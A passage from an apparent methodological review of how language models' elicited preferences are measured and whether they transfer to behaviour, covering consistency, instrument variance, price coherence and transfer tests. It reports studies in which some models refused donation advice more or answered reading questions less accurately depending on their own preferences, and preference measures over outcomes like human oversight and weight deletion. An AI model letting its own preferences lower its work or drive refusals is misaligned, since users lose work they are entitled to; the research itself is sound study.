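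Brocai and Becker ran into this limit when they compared order consistency with agreement with the human ranking. Across 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the correlation was 0.56, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It was 0.90 when they counted only the pairs furthest apart and 0.25 for the closest pairs. Their outcome was accuracy, so the figures are not direct evidence about later choices, but they show that a model's average score depends heavily on which pairs go into it. Gemma 3 4B kept only 22 per cent of its verdicts on the school texts when the order changed, yet its ranking agreed with the human one almost as well as GPT-5.4 nano's, which kept 78 per cent of its verdicts.

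A strong correlation across models can also occur when each model's individual answers are unstable. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), models answered three questionnaire items twice under identical prompts, and 70.5 per cent of the repeated answers matched exactly. But when the study averaged each model's answers over 35 repeated items, the averages from the two presentations had a correlation of 0.915 across 50 models. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so a forecast of a model's overall tendencies can succeed even when a forecast of a single choice, such as between Lisbon and Oslo, fails.

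### A judge's consistency and its Elo score

The best-known claim that consistency predicts something else about a model comes from a comparison of 24 models as judges. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj, 2025) claims that a model's consistency predicts its Elo score, which summarises how often it wins head-to-head contests. The website Chatbot Arena calculates Elo scores from the votes of people who compare two models' replies to the same question.

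Each judge read 2,800 pairs of replies, which covered 140 match-ups between other models with about 20 questions per match-up. If p is the share of a match-up's contests that one model won, with ties counted as half a win, the judge's consistency is

1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p).

A match-up split evenly contributes 0, one split 90 to 10 contributes 0.64, and one that the same option always wins contributes 1. Across the 24 judge models, the correlation between this score and the judge's own Elo score was 0.91 (95 per cent interval about 0.80 to 0.96).

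Ramaswamy and colleagues chose judges with a wide range of Elo scores, from 1008 to 1315, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. When they divided the judges into three clusters, the correlation was 0.74 for the low cluster, 0.76 for the middle cluster and 0.12 for the best models. The consistency score was useful for separating weak models from strong ones but was little help in ranking the strongest.

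Elo scores measure how much people like a model's replies, so the outcome in this study is capability as human voters see it, not any later choice by the judge. A capable model is probably better at recognising good answers and will therefore pick the stronger competitor more regularly. The ten match-ups with the widest Elo differences were enough to produce a correlation of 0.88, which fits that explanation.

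Every contest in a match-up uses a different question, so the consistency score in this study doesn't measure repeat agreement either. A judge that would give the same verdict each time it saw the same replies could still score 0 if each competitor gave the better answer to half the questions. To learn whether the score predicts later preferences, researchers would have to show the same judges the same replies again later and count how many verdicts stayed the same.

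## Repeating the measurement with other question formats

A ranking can pass every check described so far and still depend on the question format that produced it. Repeats, option orders, held-out pairs and a second wave all use the same format, so any effect it has on the answers is present in all of them. In the city study, a model might choose the more famous city when it has to pick one, but name a higher price for the more expensive city when asked what it would pay for a week there. Each ranking could be perfectly consistent, and the two could still put Lisbon and Oslo in opposite orders.

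Economists who run surveys call agreement between different measures of the same thing convergent validity. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) had models advise a household on a policy to improve water quality. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round replies, even when a household earning $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year in tax for the policy. But when asked for the most tax the household should pay, it gave median answers ranging from $575 to $1,650, even though the household now earned $100,000.

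A habit of voting yes may explain the 600 votes, since Alexander and Kling didn't swap the order of "Yes" and "No". The open-ended answers aren't a reliable standard either, because they became 2.8 times as large when Haiku could reason before naming a figure.

### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

In an August 2026 study, Hung measured how much the choice of instrument affects the results by testing eight models on the same 15 outcomes with five instruments, five times each.

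| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described states | Thurstonian strength |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points until the attached cost, given as a number, is too high | Level at which it stops |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same with the cost described in words | Level at which it stops |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another | Logarithm of the rate |
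| Self-prediction | Predicts a forced choice it is about to make | Thurstonian strength |

These scores have different units, so Hung rescaled them to give every combination of model and instrument the same average and spread. The results cover only five of the models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes had missing scores.

### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats each measurement as a sample from all the measurements that researchers could have made. Facets are the conditions that could have differed, such as the instrument or the repeat. The method divides the variance in the scores among the facets and their combinations, then estimates how well a new sample of instruments and repeats would reproduce the result.

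| Source of variance | What it captures | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A ranking common to all models and instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome | A model's own departures from that ranking, whatever the instrument | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome | Shifts that an instrument causes in every model | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome | Shifts specific to one model on one instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
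| Residual | Differences between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Hung's generalisability coefficient G uses three of these rows. With i instruments and r repeats,

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/i + 0.3279/(i × r)).

For five instruments and five repeats, G is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131), or 0.348. About a third of the variance between the models' averaged profiles would therefore recur with new instruments and repeats. For one instrument and one repeat, G is 0.0279 / 0.5521, or 0.051.

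The instrument share leaves out the residual and compares the other two terms:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876.

After allowing for noise between repeats, 87.6 per cent of the variance between models depends on the instrument. The remaining share, 0.124, is the highest G that a single instrument could reach, however many repeats the researchers collected. Doubling the repeats from five to ten raises G from 0.348 to 0.378. Doubling the instruments from five to ten instead raises it to 0.516, with the same number of answers per outcome.

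Hung concludes that a study with one instrument reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. That is too pessimistic for a claim about one model's own ranking, for example that it would rather have engaging work than repetitive work. The formula ignores the ranking that all the models share, which is part of each model's ranking too. It also ignores the shifts that an instrument causes in every model, which are errors for this purpose. Adding both gives

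(0.1883 + 0.0279) / [0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/i + 0.3279/(i × r)].

This is 0.65 for five instruments and five repeats, and 0.21 for one of each. A ranking from a single instrument is still a poor predictor of the rankings other instruments would give, but it is considerably better than you would expect from 0.051.

### How firm the 87.6 per cent is

Some instrument share would appear even if all the instruments measured the same preferences, because the scores are noisy and some instruments are more precise than others. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which all five instruments measured a single set of preferences for each model. The share averaged 0.278, with a 95th percentile of 0.365 and a maximum of 0.442. The real share was 0.876, far above this range. Removing any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that don't vary by intensity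 leaves it between 0.777 and 0.934.

The instruments clearly gave different results about how these models differ, but the size of that discrepancy may not be the same for other models. The five models had similar profiles, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. When models barely differ, even modest instrument effects account for a large share of the variation in results. Claude's profile had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.54 with the other five, although its missing answers may partly explain this. Gemini also gave an answer of exactly zero on 96 per cent of the exchange-rate questions, so that instrument provided almost no information about its preferences.

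A coefficient from five models can also be very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to safety tests of five models and estimated a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

Hung's five instruments were in practice three families: choices, ramps and exchange rates. Averaged over all eight models, the rankings from forced choice and self-prediction had a correlation of 0.99, which is unsurprising because in self-prediction the model predicts its own forced choices. The two ramps had a correlation of 0.86. If these near-duplicates also show similar differences between models, 0.348 is probably higher than five independent instruments would give.

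The agreement largely disappeared between families. Forced choice had a correlation of 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Because there were only 15 outcomes, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, running from about −0.51 to 0.52 and from −0.70 to 0.26 respectively. They are compatible with moderate agreement but not with a correlation close to 0.99.

Hung predicted that all the correlations would be positive. Two correlations, both involving the verbal ramp, were not, and Hung warns that a wording error may explain them. The ramp's published source describes only unpleasant outcomes, so Hung had to write the wording for pleasant ones and may have reversed the scale. A complete reversal is unlikely, because correcting it would turn the correlation of 0.86 between the two ramps into −0.86. An error that affected only some outcomes is still possible.

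Hung also analysed each outcome separately. The coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. It was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, memory between conversations and leaving a distressing conversation. A zero means that Hung found no stable difference between the models across the five instruments, which could happen even if the models aren't indifferent to the outcome.

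### Prices that don't fit one set of values

Ford and colleagues tested the stricter requirement that a model's answers to two kinds of price question follow from one set of dollar values. They wrote three user descriptions for each of three subjects (flights, apartments and hotels), nine combinations in all, and asked every question 15 times. For each combination, they found the item values, in dollars, that best fitted all the average answers, and measured the remaining error. Five of the six models failed in all nine combinations, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four.

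They also made two local checks, which show where the answers conflict:

- The path check splits a comparison into steps. If flight B could cost $40 more than flight A, and flight C could cost $30 more than B, then C should be able to cost $70 more than A.
- The price check compares a stated price change with the one implied by two maximum prices, as in the earlier hotel example.

In the table, the remaining error is a percentage of the average listed price. A check fails when the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. A reversal means the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favour opposite offers.

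| Model | Error: flights | Error: apartments | Error: hotels | Path checks failed | Price checks failed | Price checks reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
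| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen has the fewest failures but the largest error for hotels. Its answers probably varied more between repeats, which makes each gap harder to distinguish from chance. A low failure rate can therefore come from noisy answers as well as consistent ones, so researchers should also report the size of the gaps.

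Most of the failures for flights and apartments are small in dollars, and few reverse the choice. The hotel errors are much larger, but the hotel test was unusual, with rooms that had 0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars and cost $100, $550 or $1,000 a night. Ford and colleagues assume that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget. Some of the hotel gaps could therefore come from a sensible reading of the user's description.

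On four extra paths, the gap grew for every model when the steps were smaller. GPT-OSS's average gap rose from 8.3 per cent of the price with two steps to 36.2 per cent with 16.

These results show that researchers can't assume two price formats are interchangeable, even when both call for an answer in dollars. They aren't evidence about the models' own preferences, because the models were judging for a described user.

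### Offering a neutral answer

Changing only the permitted answers can also change a study's conclusion. *Mind the Gap* compared two rankings of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, for each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, the researchers asked each model which of two values should take priority. For the revealed ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas and counted each action it chose as a win for the values behind that action. The models answered with and without the options "equal" and "it depends", and the researchers dropped those neutral answers before calculating the rankings.

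The last column of the table shows how the match between the two rankings correlated with a general capability index across 16 of the models.

| Where the model could answer neutrally | Match between the rankings | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Stated questions only | Much higher; Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
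| Stated questions and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

A researcher who used only the middle design could report that models largely act on their stated values, and that more capable models do so more. Neither conclusion would hold in the other two designs. Even in the middle design, the link with capability is weak, since a second way of calculating the correlation gave p = 0.11.

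Dropping neutral answers explains much of this pattern. In the stated questions, it removes the pairs on which a model has no clear opinion, so the remaining pairs give a clearer ranking. In the dilemmas, many models answered neutrally so often that too few choices remained to support a ranking. Researchers who include a neutral option should therefore report the number of choices behind each ranking alongside the correlation.

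### No stable preference, or different questions

When two formats give conflicting results, the model may have no stable preference, or the formats may measure different things. Economists have argued over the same two explanations since the 1970s, when experiments found that people often choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Some concluded that people construct their preferences as they answer, while others attributed the results to how preferences were measured.

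O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that stable preferences can also produce this pattern when answers are noisy and people differ. Using only group totals, they found that 80 to 90 per cent of past experiments were compatible with stable preferences. But when they linked each person's choices to that person's prices, and assumed that preferences and noise follow bell curves, they rejected stability in about 80 per cent of 84 groups.

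Researchers can collect such linked data from a language model because they can ask it both questions as often as they like. Under the basic assumptions of O'Donoghue and colleagues, a respondent with a stable preference should favour the same option more than half the time in both formats. If a model picks Lisbon over Oslo in 80 of 100 choices but prices Oslo higher in 70 of 100 pairs of valuations, ordinary noise is a poor explanation for the difference.

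Some apparent contradictions come from asking different questions. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner. They then had each model play Peter, who earns $80,000, and say which of two women he likes. A model can answer that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the woman with the higher income. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation from a stated preference, but the first question asks for a belief about people in general.

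The result can also depend on how researchers measure a given quality. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI replies with how they rated actual replies. The two barely agreed when the researchers measured each quality from features of the text, but agreed better when they used other participants' impressions of that quality.

Hung's results fit this explanation fairly well, since instruments agreed within a family and disagreed between families. The rate at which a model trades one outcome for another is a different quantity from the point at which it finds a downside too large, and a model could give stable answers about both. If so, generalisability theory is a poor tool for combining them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants as interchangeable only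 if they measure the same thing and share a task and answer format. Hung's instruments don't meet that condition, so averaging 38 of them, the number needed for a coefficient of 0.80, might only give a precise average of unrelated quantities.

Differences between the questions explain the results of Ford and colleagues less convincingly. Their path check uses one question type throughout, and the answers should be related by simple addition, yet five of the six models failed at least 38 per cent of these checks. Setting aside budget effects, which they exclude, the most likely explanation is that no single set of values produced the answers. The model may instead switch between several preference orderings, as Chawla and colleagues propose, and different formats may favour different orderings.

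Neither explanation fits every case. Human oversight had a high coefficient across Hung's instruments. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found strong correlations between what models said and what they did, but only for certain models and more clearly in some conditions than others. Researchers should therefore judge agreement separately for each model and outcome. They should also include at least one pair of questions whose answers are logically linked, because a conflict between those answers is much harder to attribute to a difference in meaning.

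### How many instruments to use

For a claim about how one model ranks a set of options, a sensible minimum is three instruments from three different families, each repeated at least five times. If there are only two instruments and they disagree, nobody can tell which is unusual. A third may agree with one of them. Hung's variances also support a minimum of three. The next table shows how many instruments each kind of claim would need with five repeats.

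| Coefficient | One model's own ranking | How models' rankings differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.80 | 11 | 38 |

Three instruments therefore give only moderate reliability, and these numbers come from one study of five similar models. Claims about how two models' rankings differ need far more evidence. Until researchers have it, they should limit such claims to the instruments they used.

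The three families should require different kinds of answer. One can be a forced choice, another a price or a threshold, and the third a task with consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), for example, 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose. A forced choice that is reworded or given a neutral option is a useful control, but it doesn't count as a new family. A prediction of the same choice doesn't count as one either.

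The extra measurements can take far fewer requests than the forced choices, which take 6,000 in the city study. Asking what the model would pay for a week in each of the 25 cities, 20 times each, takes 500. For the task, the model could choose which of two cities to write a short travel guide about, and then write it. Sixty pairs in both orders, five times each, would take 600 requests. The model's choices might reflect which guide is easier to write rather than which city it prefers, so the researchers should decide in advance how they will interpret a mismatch with the other results.

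Researchers also need to check that agreement between instruments comes from the preference rather than something simpler, such as a city's fame. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses a suitable design, testing whether related measures agree and unrelated ones don't. In the city study, the researchers could add a forced choice about which city is better known. If the preference ranking matches the fame ranking more closely than it matches the price ranking, fame may explain most of the choices.

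The plan should state how closely the rankings have to agree. With 25 cities, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.13 to 0.75, so a pass mark near 0.50 would be hard to apply. If the rankings fall short of the pass mark, the researchers should publish each one under the name of its question format instead of averaging them.

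## Testing whether elicited preferences predict other behaviour

A model could rank Lisbon above Oslo in every format of preference question and still treat the two cities alike in everything else it does. A behavioural transfer test checks whether preferences measured in one context predict what the model does in another, where nobody asks what it prefers.

### Designing the test

In the city study, the test could run as follows:

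1. Fit the ranking of the 25 cities and freeze it.
2. Choose a behaviour, a way to measure it and the smallest effect that would matter, and add all three to the registered plan.
3. Observe the behaviour in new conversations that contain nothing from the preference questions.
4. Run a positive control, which is a change to the prompt that ought to alter the behaviour whatever the model prefers.

Researchers can more safely compare a model's work across two conditions if the task stays the same and only its consequence varies. They could ask the model to translate the same passage each time, tell it that the fee will pay for a campaign to promote tourism in Lisbon or in Oslo, and compare the quality of the translations. Comparing travel guides to the two cities would be less safe, since a model may write a better guide to Lisbon simply because it knows more about Lisbon.

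Slama and colleagues point out that most earlier studies skipped the third step. Those studies measured preferences and behaviour in the same session, so the models may simply have acted in line with answers that were still in their context.

The positive control matters most when the test finds no difference. If the translations for Lisbon and Oslo are equally good, the model may have no preference that affects its work. But it may translate equally well whatever the prompt says, or the judges may be unable to tell a good translation from a slightly better one. The control tests the last two explanations by adding "Please make this the best translation you can" to the prompt. If the judges favour the new translations, the prompt can change quality and the judges can detect the change.

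### Five models and 72 entities

Slama and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran tests of this kind on five models from two providers. They don't name the models, so nobody else can rerun the tests on them. Each model compared 72 entities that a user might donate money to, judging each of the 2,556 possible pairs five times. Simulated users then asked the models for advice or help in separate conversations.

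The table gives rank correlations between the preference scores and each behaviour. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. For refusals, a positive value means the model refused more often when it ranked the entities low.

| Model | Choosing between two donations | Dividing $100,000 | Refusing donation advice | Reading accuracy, 9,427 questions | Reading accuracy, 3,270 questions |
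|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.07 |

### Is donation advice a new behaviour?

The correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 are weaker evidence that preferences carry over into advice than they seem, because the two questions are very similar. To measure preferences, Slama and colleagues asked which of two entities "has the most positive impact on the world". To get advice, they wrote a prompt in which a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of the two to give it to. In both cases they acknowledged that the answer was subjective and asked for only a name. People who donate money presumably want it to do good, so a model with no preferences of its own could answer both questions from the same beliefs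 about which entity does more good. The request to divide $100,000 is even closer to the preference question, since they told the model to give more to "more useful" entities.

The questions about impact and donations also appear to be nearly the same. Switching from one to the other changed the order of the entities less than switching from pairs to a single list. When the models ranked 36 of the entities in a list, by almost the same criterion, the lists correlated at only 0.91 to 0.92 with the scores from pairs. This comparison is rough because the lists covered half as many entities. Donation advice matters in practice, because a model asked where to donate will usually recommend the entity it ranks higher, but it is better evidence of agreement between wordings than of transfer to a new behaviour.

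Slama and colleagues kept refusals rare in the main runs by making each reply begin with a statement of compliance. They then repeated the donation question without this technique and counted the attempts each model needed to give an answer, up to 100. All five models needed more attempts for entities they ranked low. The models hadn't been asked to express a ranking by refusing, so a similarity between the questions can't explain this result as easily.

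Another possible explanation is that developers train models to avoid recommending controversial organisations, which the models may also rank low. The reasons the models gave for refusing fit this explanation. In three models, appeals to neutrality (including concerns about sensitivity) made up 27 to 30 per cent of refusals for the least-preferred quarter of entities, but 1 to 2 per cent for the most-preferred quarter. Another team could rate how controversial the entities are beforehand, then check whether preference still predicts refusals among equally controversial ones.

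### Reading questions and agentic tasks

The reading test is a clearer case of transfer. A user in a competition promised to donate a $1,000 prize to one of the entities if the model correctly answered a yes-or-no question about a passage. The entity had no bearing on the right answer. Models B and C were more accurate when a preferred entity would receive the prize, Model D tended to be less accurate, and Models A and E showed no significant relationship between preference and accuracy.

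These correlations make the effect look larger than it is. For Model C, a correlation of 0.64 corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 88.9 per cent for the least-preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers in 9,427. The correlation is high because each entity's accuracy is an average over thousands of questions, so there is little noise to obscure a small trend.

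Model D's results are hard to attribute to one motive. It refused donation advice more often for entities it ranked low, but it refused reading questions more often when an entity it ranked high would benefit (a correlation of −0.54 on the table's scale for refusals).

Slama and colleagues also tried agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools such as web search. They ran 53 general and 16 cybersecurity tasks five times per entity, using only each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities. No model showed a significant difference between the two groups, but they warn that the tests could have missed small effects.

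These tests can't rule out effects as small as those in the reading test. As a rough estimate, if half of all attempts succeed and the runs are independent, 1,325 runs on each side give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points in the general tasks. In the cybersecurity tasks, with 400 runs on each side, the difference would have to be about 10 points to have the same chance of being detected. Detecting an effect of 0.6 points, like Model C's in the reading test, would take more than 100,000 runs on each side, though an analysis that paired runs of the same task would need fewer.

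### Writing for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition is the strictest transfer test so far. It started from rankings that predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. The two prompts for each task differed only in the outcome the sponsor would fund, which came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three language models judged each pair of texts in both orders.

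The table shows how often the judges preferred the text written under the condition named first. The overall column includes 95 per cent intervals.

| Comparison | Overall | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% (48.7 to 53.6) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Direct request for effort or none | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
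| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| Preferred outcome or standard prompt | 48.6% (45.7 to 51.4) | 45.3% | 49.2% | 50.7% | 49.0% |

The request for effort is the main positive control. It improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. It also rules out a ceiling effect under the standard prompt, which offered funding for a children's hospital. Adding a request for effort to that prompt produced clearly better work, but replacing the hospital with a preferred outcome did not.

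Developers train models to follow instructions, so the direct-request control doesn't show that a promised outcome can affect quality. The harmful-outcome control is closer to the main test because it changed only the promised consequence, and the models wrote worse. But Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the decline may come from that training. None of the controls shows that a desirable outcome can make these models write better, which is what the main test needed to detect.

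Essay lengths and programming results support the judges' verdict. Asking for effort lengthened essays by about 17 words on average, while offering a preferred outcome added 0.3. On programming problems, where tests decide whether the answer is right, the models solved 57.7 per cent when the prompt offered a preferred outcome, 59.5 per cent when it offered a dispreferred one and 57.3 per cent when it offered none.

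### What the null result excludes

The interval around 51.2 per cent rules out a large average effect. At its upper limit of 53.6 per cent, a preferred outcome would raise the win rate 3.6 points above an even split, about an eighth of the 26.8-point increase from a direct request.

The win rates also exclude ties, which made up 4,535 of the 8,400 pairs. When ties are included, texts for preferred outcomes won about one more comparison per 100 than they lost, with an upper limit of about three more. Most readers would not notice an average difference in writing quality this small.

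The test rules out much less for any single model. Each combination of model and task had 300 pairs, and an average of about 138 had a winner. Zhou and Ackerman widened the intervals to about 13 percentage points either side of the estimate to allow for 28 tests. A combination would need a true win rate of about 67 per cent to have an 80 per cent chance of counting as positive. None of the 28 counted as positive, but the test could easily have missed a model whose preferences moderately improved its essays.

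The results also leave open whether very strong preferences have an effect. If preferences worked as incentives, the effect should be larger for pairs with a wider difference between the two fitted strengths. The data show no such trend. The odds of a win for the preferred outcome rose by a factor of only 1.03 for each unit of difference, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. But the data don't exclude a trend, because the differences ran up to 4.2 units, and a factor of 1.14 per unit would turn an even split into a win rate of about 63 per cent over four units.

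### Preferences that might not improve writing

In three of Zhou and Ackerman's four subject areas, every outcome saved human or animal lives. A model may prefer saving 60 giraffes to saving one jellyfish and still have no reason to do poor work to save the jellyfish. The fourth area, political policies, included proposals the models consistently ranked low, such as a national ban on abortion. But wider preference gaps didn't reliably produce more wins there either.

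The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. Alternatively, Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness could outweigh a preference, so that a model does good work whoever benefits, just as an accountant may prefer one client's cause but keep every client's books with the same care.

Preferences may show more clearly when the preferred outcome is the task itself rather than a reward for doing it well. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which models used unreliable tools to try to send bitcoin to various recipients. The researchers counted how many times each model tried before it gave up, and separately asked it to rate a $10 donation to each recipient from 0 to 100. The correlation between attempts and ratings was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is evidence that elicited preferences sometimes affect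 effort, although a model may also give up sooner on recipients that it learned to distrust in training.

A preference could also affect which tasks a model chooses, without improving its work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task. They chose the shorter one more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This shows a disposition to choose, but it isn't a transfer test, because the study didn't use a separately measured ranking to predict the choices. Researchers could turn it into one by asking the models about the tasks in earlier conversations and checking whether the answers predict the choices.

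Elicited preferences can also fail to predict behaviour that follows a clear pattern. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated how much weight three models gave to their own earnings, a partner's earnings, equality and the environment. They used 15 elicitation tasks, in which the model makes one-off choices, and three games lasting one to five rounds. In one game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the pair.

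All three models valued their own and their partner's earnings about equally in the elicitation tasks, but gave almost no weight to their partner's earnings in the games. Predictions based on preferences fitted to the elicitation tasks underestimated what the models would earn for themselves in the last round, in every combination of model and game.

A statistical model fitted to one game kept some predictive value in the others, so the games weren't simply too noisy to predict. Some of that predictive value may come from habits, because Abels and colleagues also carried over tendencies such as repeating the previous move. The game prompts also told the AI models which fixed rule the partner followed, which may have made the partner seem less like a person whose earnings matter. The tasks and the games may therefore have measured concern for different kinds of recipient.

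### Choosing outcomes, controls and corrections

Before choosing a behaviour to test, researchers should ask whether a model with no preferences could produce the predicted result just by understanding the question. Such a model could do this for donation advice, but not for reading accuracy.

The more closely a behaviour resembles the preference question, the more likely the two are to match and the less a match shows. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's medical decisions described its actions much better than the preferences it stated. The inferred preferences had some advantage from the start because they came from the same kind of decision.

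The measure of behaviour should have room to rise and fall, and at least one version should not depend on a judge's opinion. For example, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both a judge's rating of effort and the length of the reply. Length alone is a poor measure of quality, but it can reveal a change the judge missed or cast doubt on one the judge reported.

A transfer test of task performance needs three comparisons besides the main one:

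- a direct request for better work, to show that quality can change
- a consequence that should matter to almost any model, to show that the model takes account of consequences
- the same task with no consequence, to show whether a preferred outcome helps or a dispreferred one hurts

Researchers should run these checks on every model and task in the study, because sensitivity varies. Asking for effort improved translations in only four of Zhou and Ackerman's seven models, so the null result for translations is weaker evidence than the one for essays.

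Testing many combinations makes false positives likely. With 28 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 76 per cent even if preferences have no effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 28, or about 0.0018. Holm's method, which Abels and colleagues used for their nine comparisons, is never less sensitive than the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 9, the next with 0.05 / 8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

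The correction for multiple tests has to cover every test that could support the claim. Slama and colleagues set their significance level at 0.025 because they had two sets of reading questions, but they also had five models. Ten tests could therefore support the claim that at least one model's preferences affect its accuracy, so the level should be 0.005. Models B and C meet that level on both sets of questions, while Model D meets it on neither (p = 0.044 and 0.014).

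These corrections guard against false positives, but they also make real effects harder to detect. A researcher who hopes to find no effect could therefore get that result by running many small tests and correcting strictly. To claim there is no effect, researchers should estimate one overall effect and show that its entire confidence interval lies within limits they set in advance.

In the city study, the limits could be win rates of 45 and 55 per cent. If the true rate is 50 per cent, about 1,050 independent comparisons with a winner give an 80 per cent chance that the whole 95 per cent interval falls between these limits. If the same share of pairs end in ties as in Zhou and Ackerman's study, the researchers will need about 2,300 pairs of translations.

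## Deciding what the evidence says about latent preferences

Suppose the prompt in the city study told the model to pick whichever city comes first in the alphabet. The model would choose Lisbon over Oslo every time, in both orders. Its choices would contain no cycles, and an alphabetical list would predict every held-out pair, including pairs with cities the researchers had never asked about. If the same instruction began every prompt, a second wave would match the first, and ranking the cities by price would give the same order as ranking them by choices. But the ordering comes from the instruction and would vanish if the researchers deleted it.

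The example raises a question of construct validity, which is whether a score measures what it is named after. Consistency checks can't answer it. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a human rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". The ratings will be stable, and repeating them won't show that they measure informativeness instead of helpfulness. A model might similarly treat "Which city do you prefer?" as a question about which city guidebooks praise most.

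### What the alphabetical control establishes

Slama and colleagues ran a version of this example as a control. Besides ranking 36 entities by their impact on the world, their five models alphabetized them, once by comparing pairs and once as a single list.

| Rankings compared | Correlation across the five models |
|---|---|
| Alphabetical: pairs and list | 0.999 or higher |
| Impact: pairs and list | 0.91 to 0.92 |
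| Alphabetical and impact, both from pairs | 0.06 to 0.09 |

The control shows that the models can rank reliably in both formats, and that the impact ranking isn't simply alphabetical. A slight bias towards entities early in the alphabet is still possible, because with 36 entities a correlation of 0.07 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.26 to 0.39.

Slama and colleagues conclude that the impact rankings reflect actual value judgements, but their control doesn't establish this because it excludes only one simple ordering. Fame, or how warmly newspapers write about each entity, could still explain the rankings. Consistency isn't enough to show a value judgement either, since the alphabetical rankings were the most consistent in the study and don't imply that the models prefer names beginning with A.

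### Following the prompt or playing a character

To test whether a ranking comes from the prompt, researchers can remove the phrase that sets the criterion, such as "most positive impact". They might offer two cities and ask the model to write about one, without saying how to choose. If the ranking disappears, it depended on that phrase. Researchers can also give an instruction that conflicts with the ranking, such as to choose alphabetically, and look at the model's mistakes. If a lasting preference influences its choices, the mistakes should favour the cities it ranked higher before.

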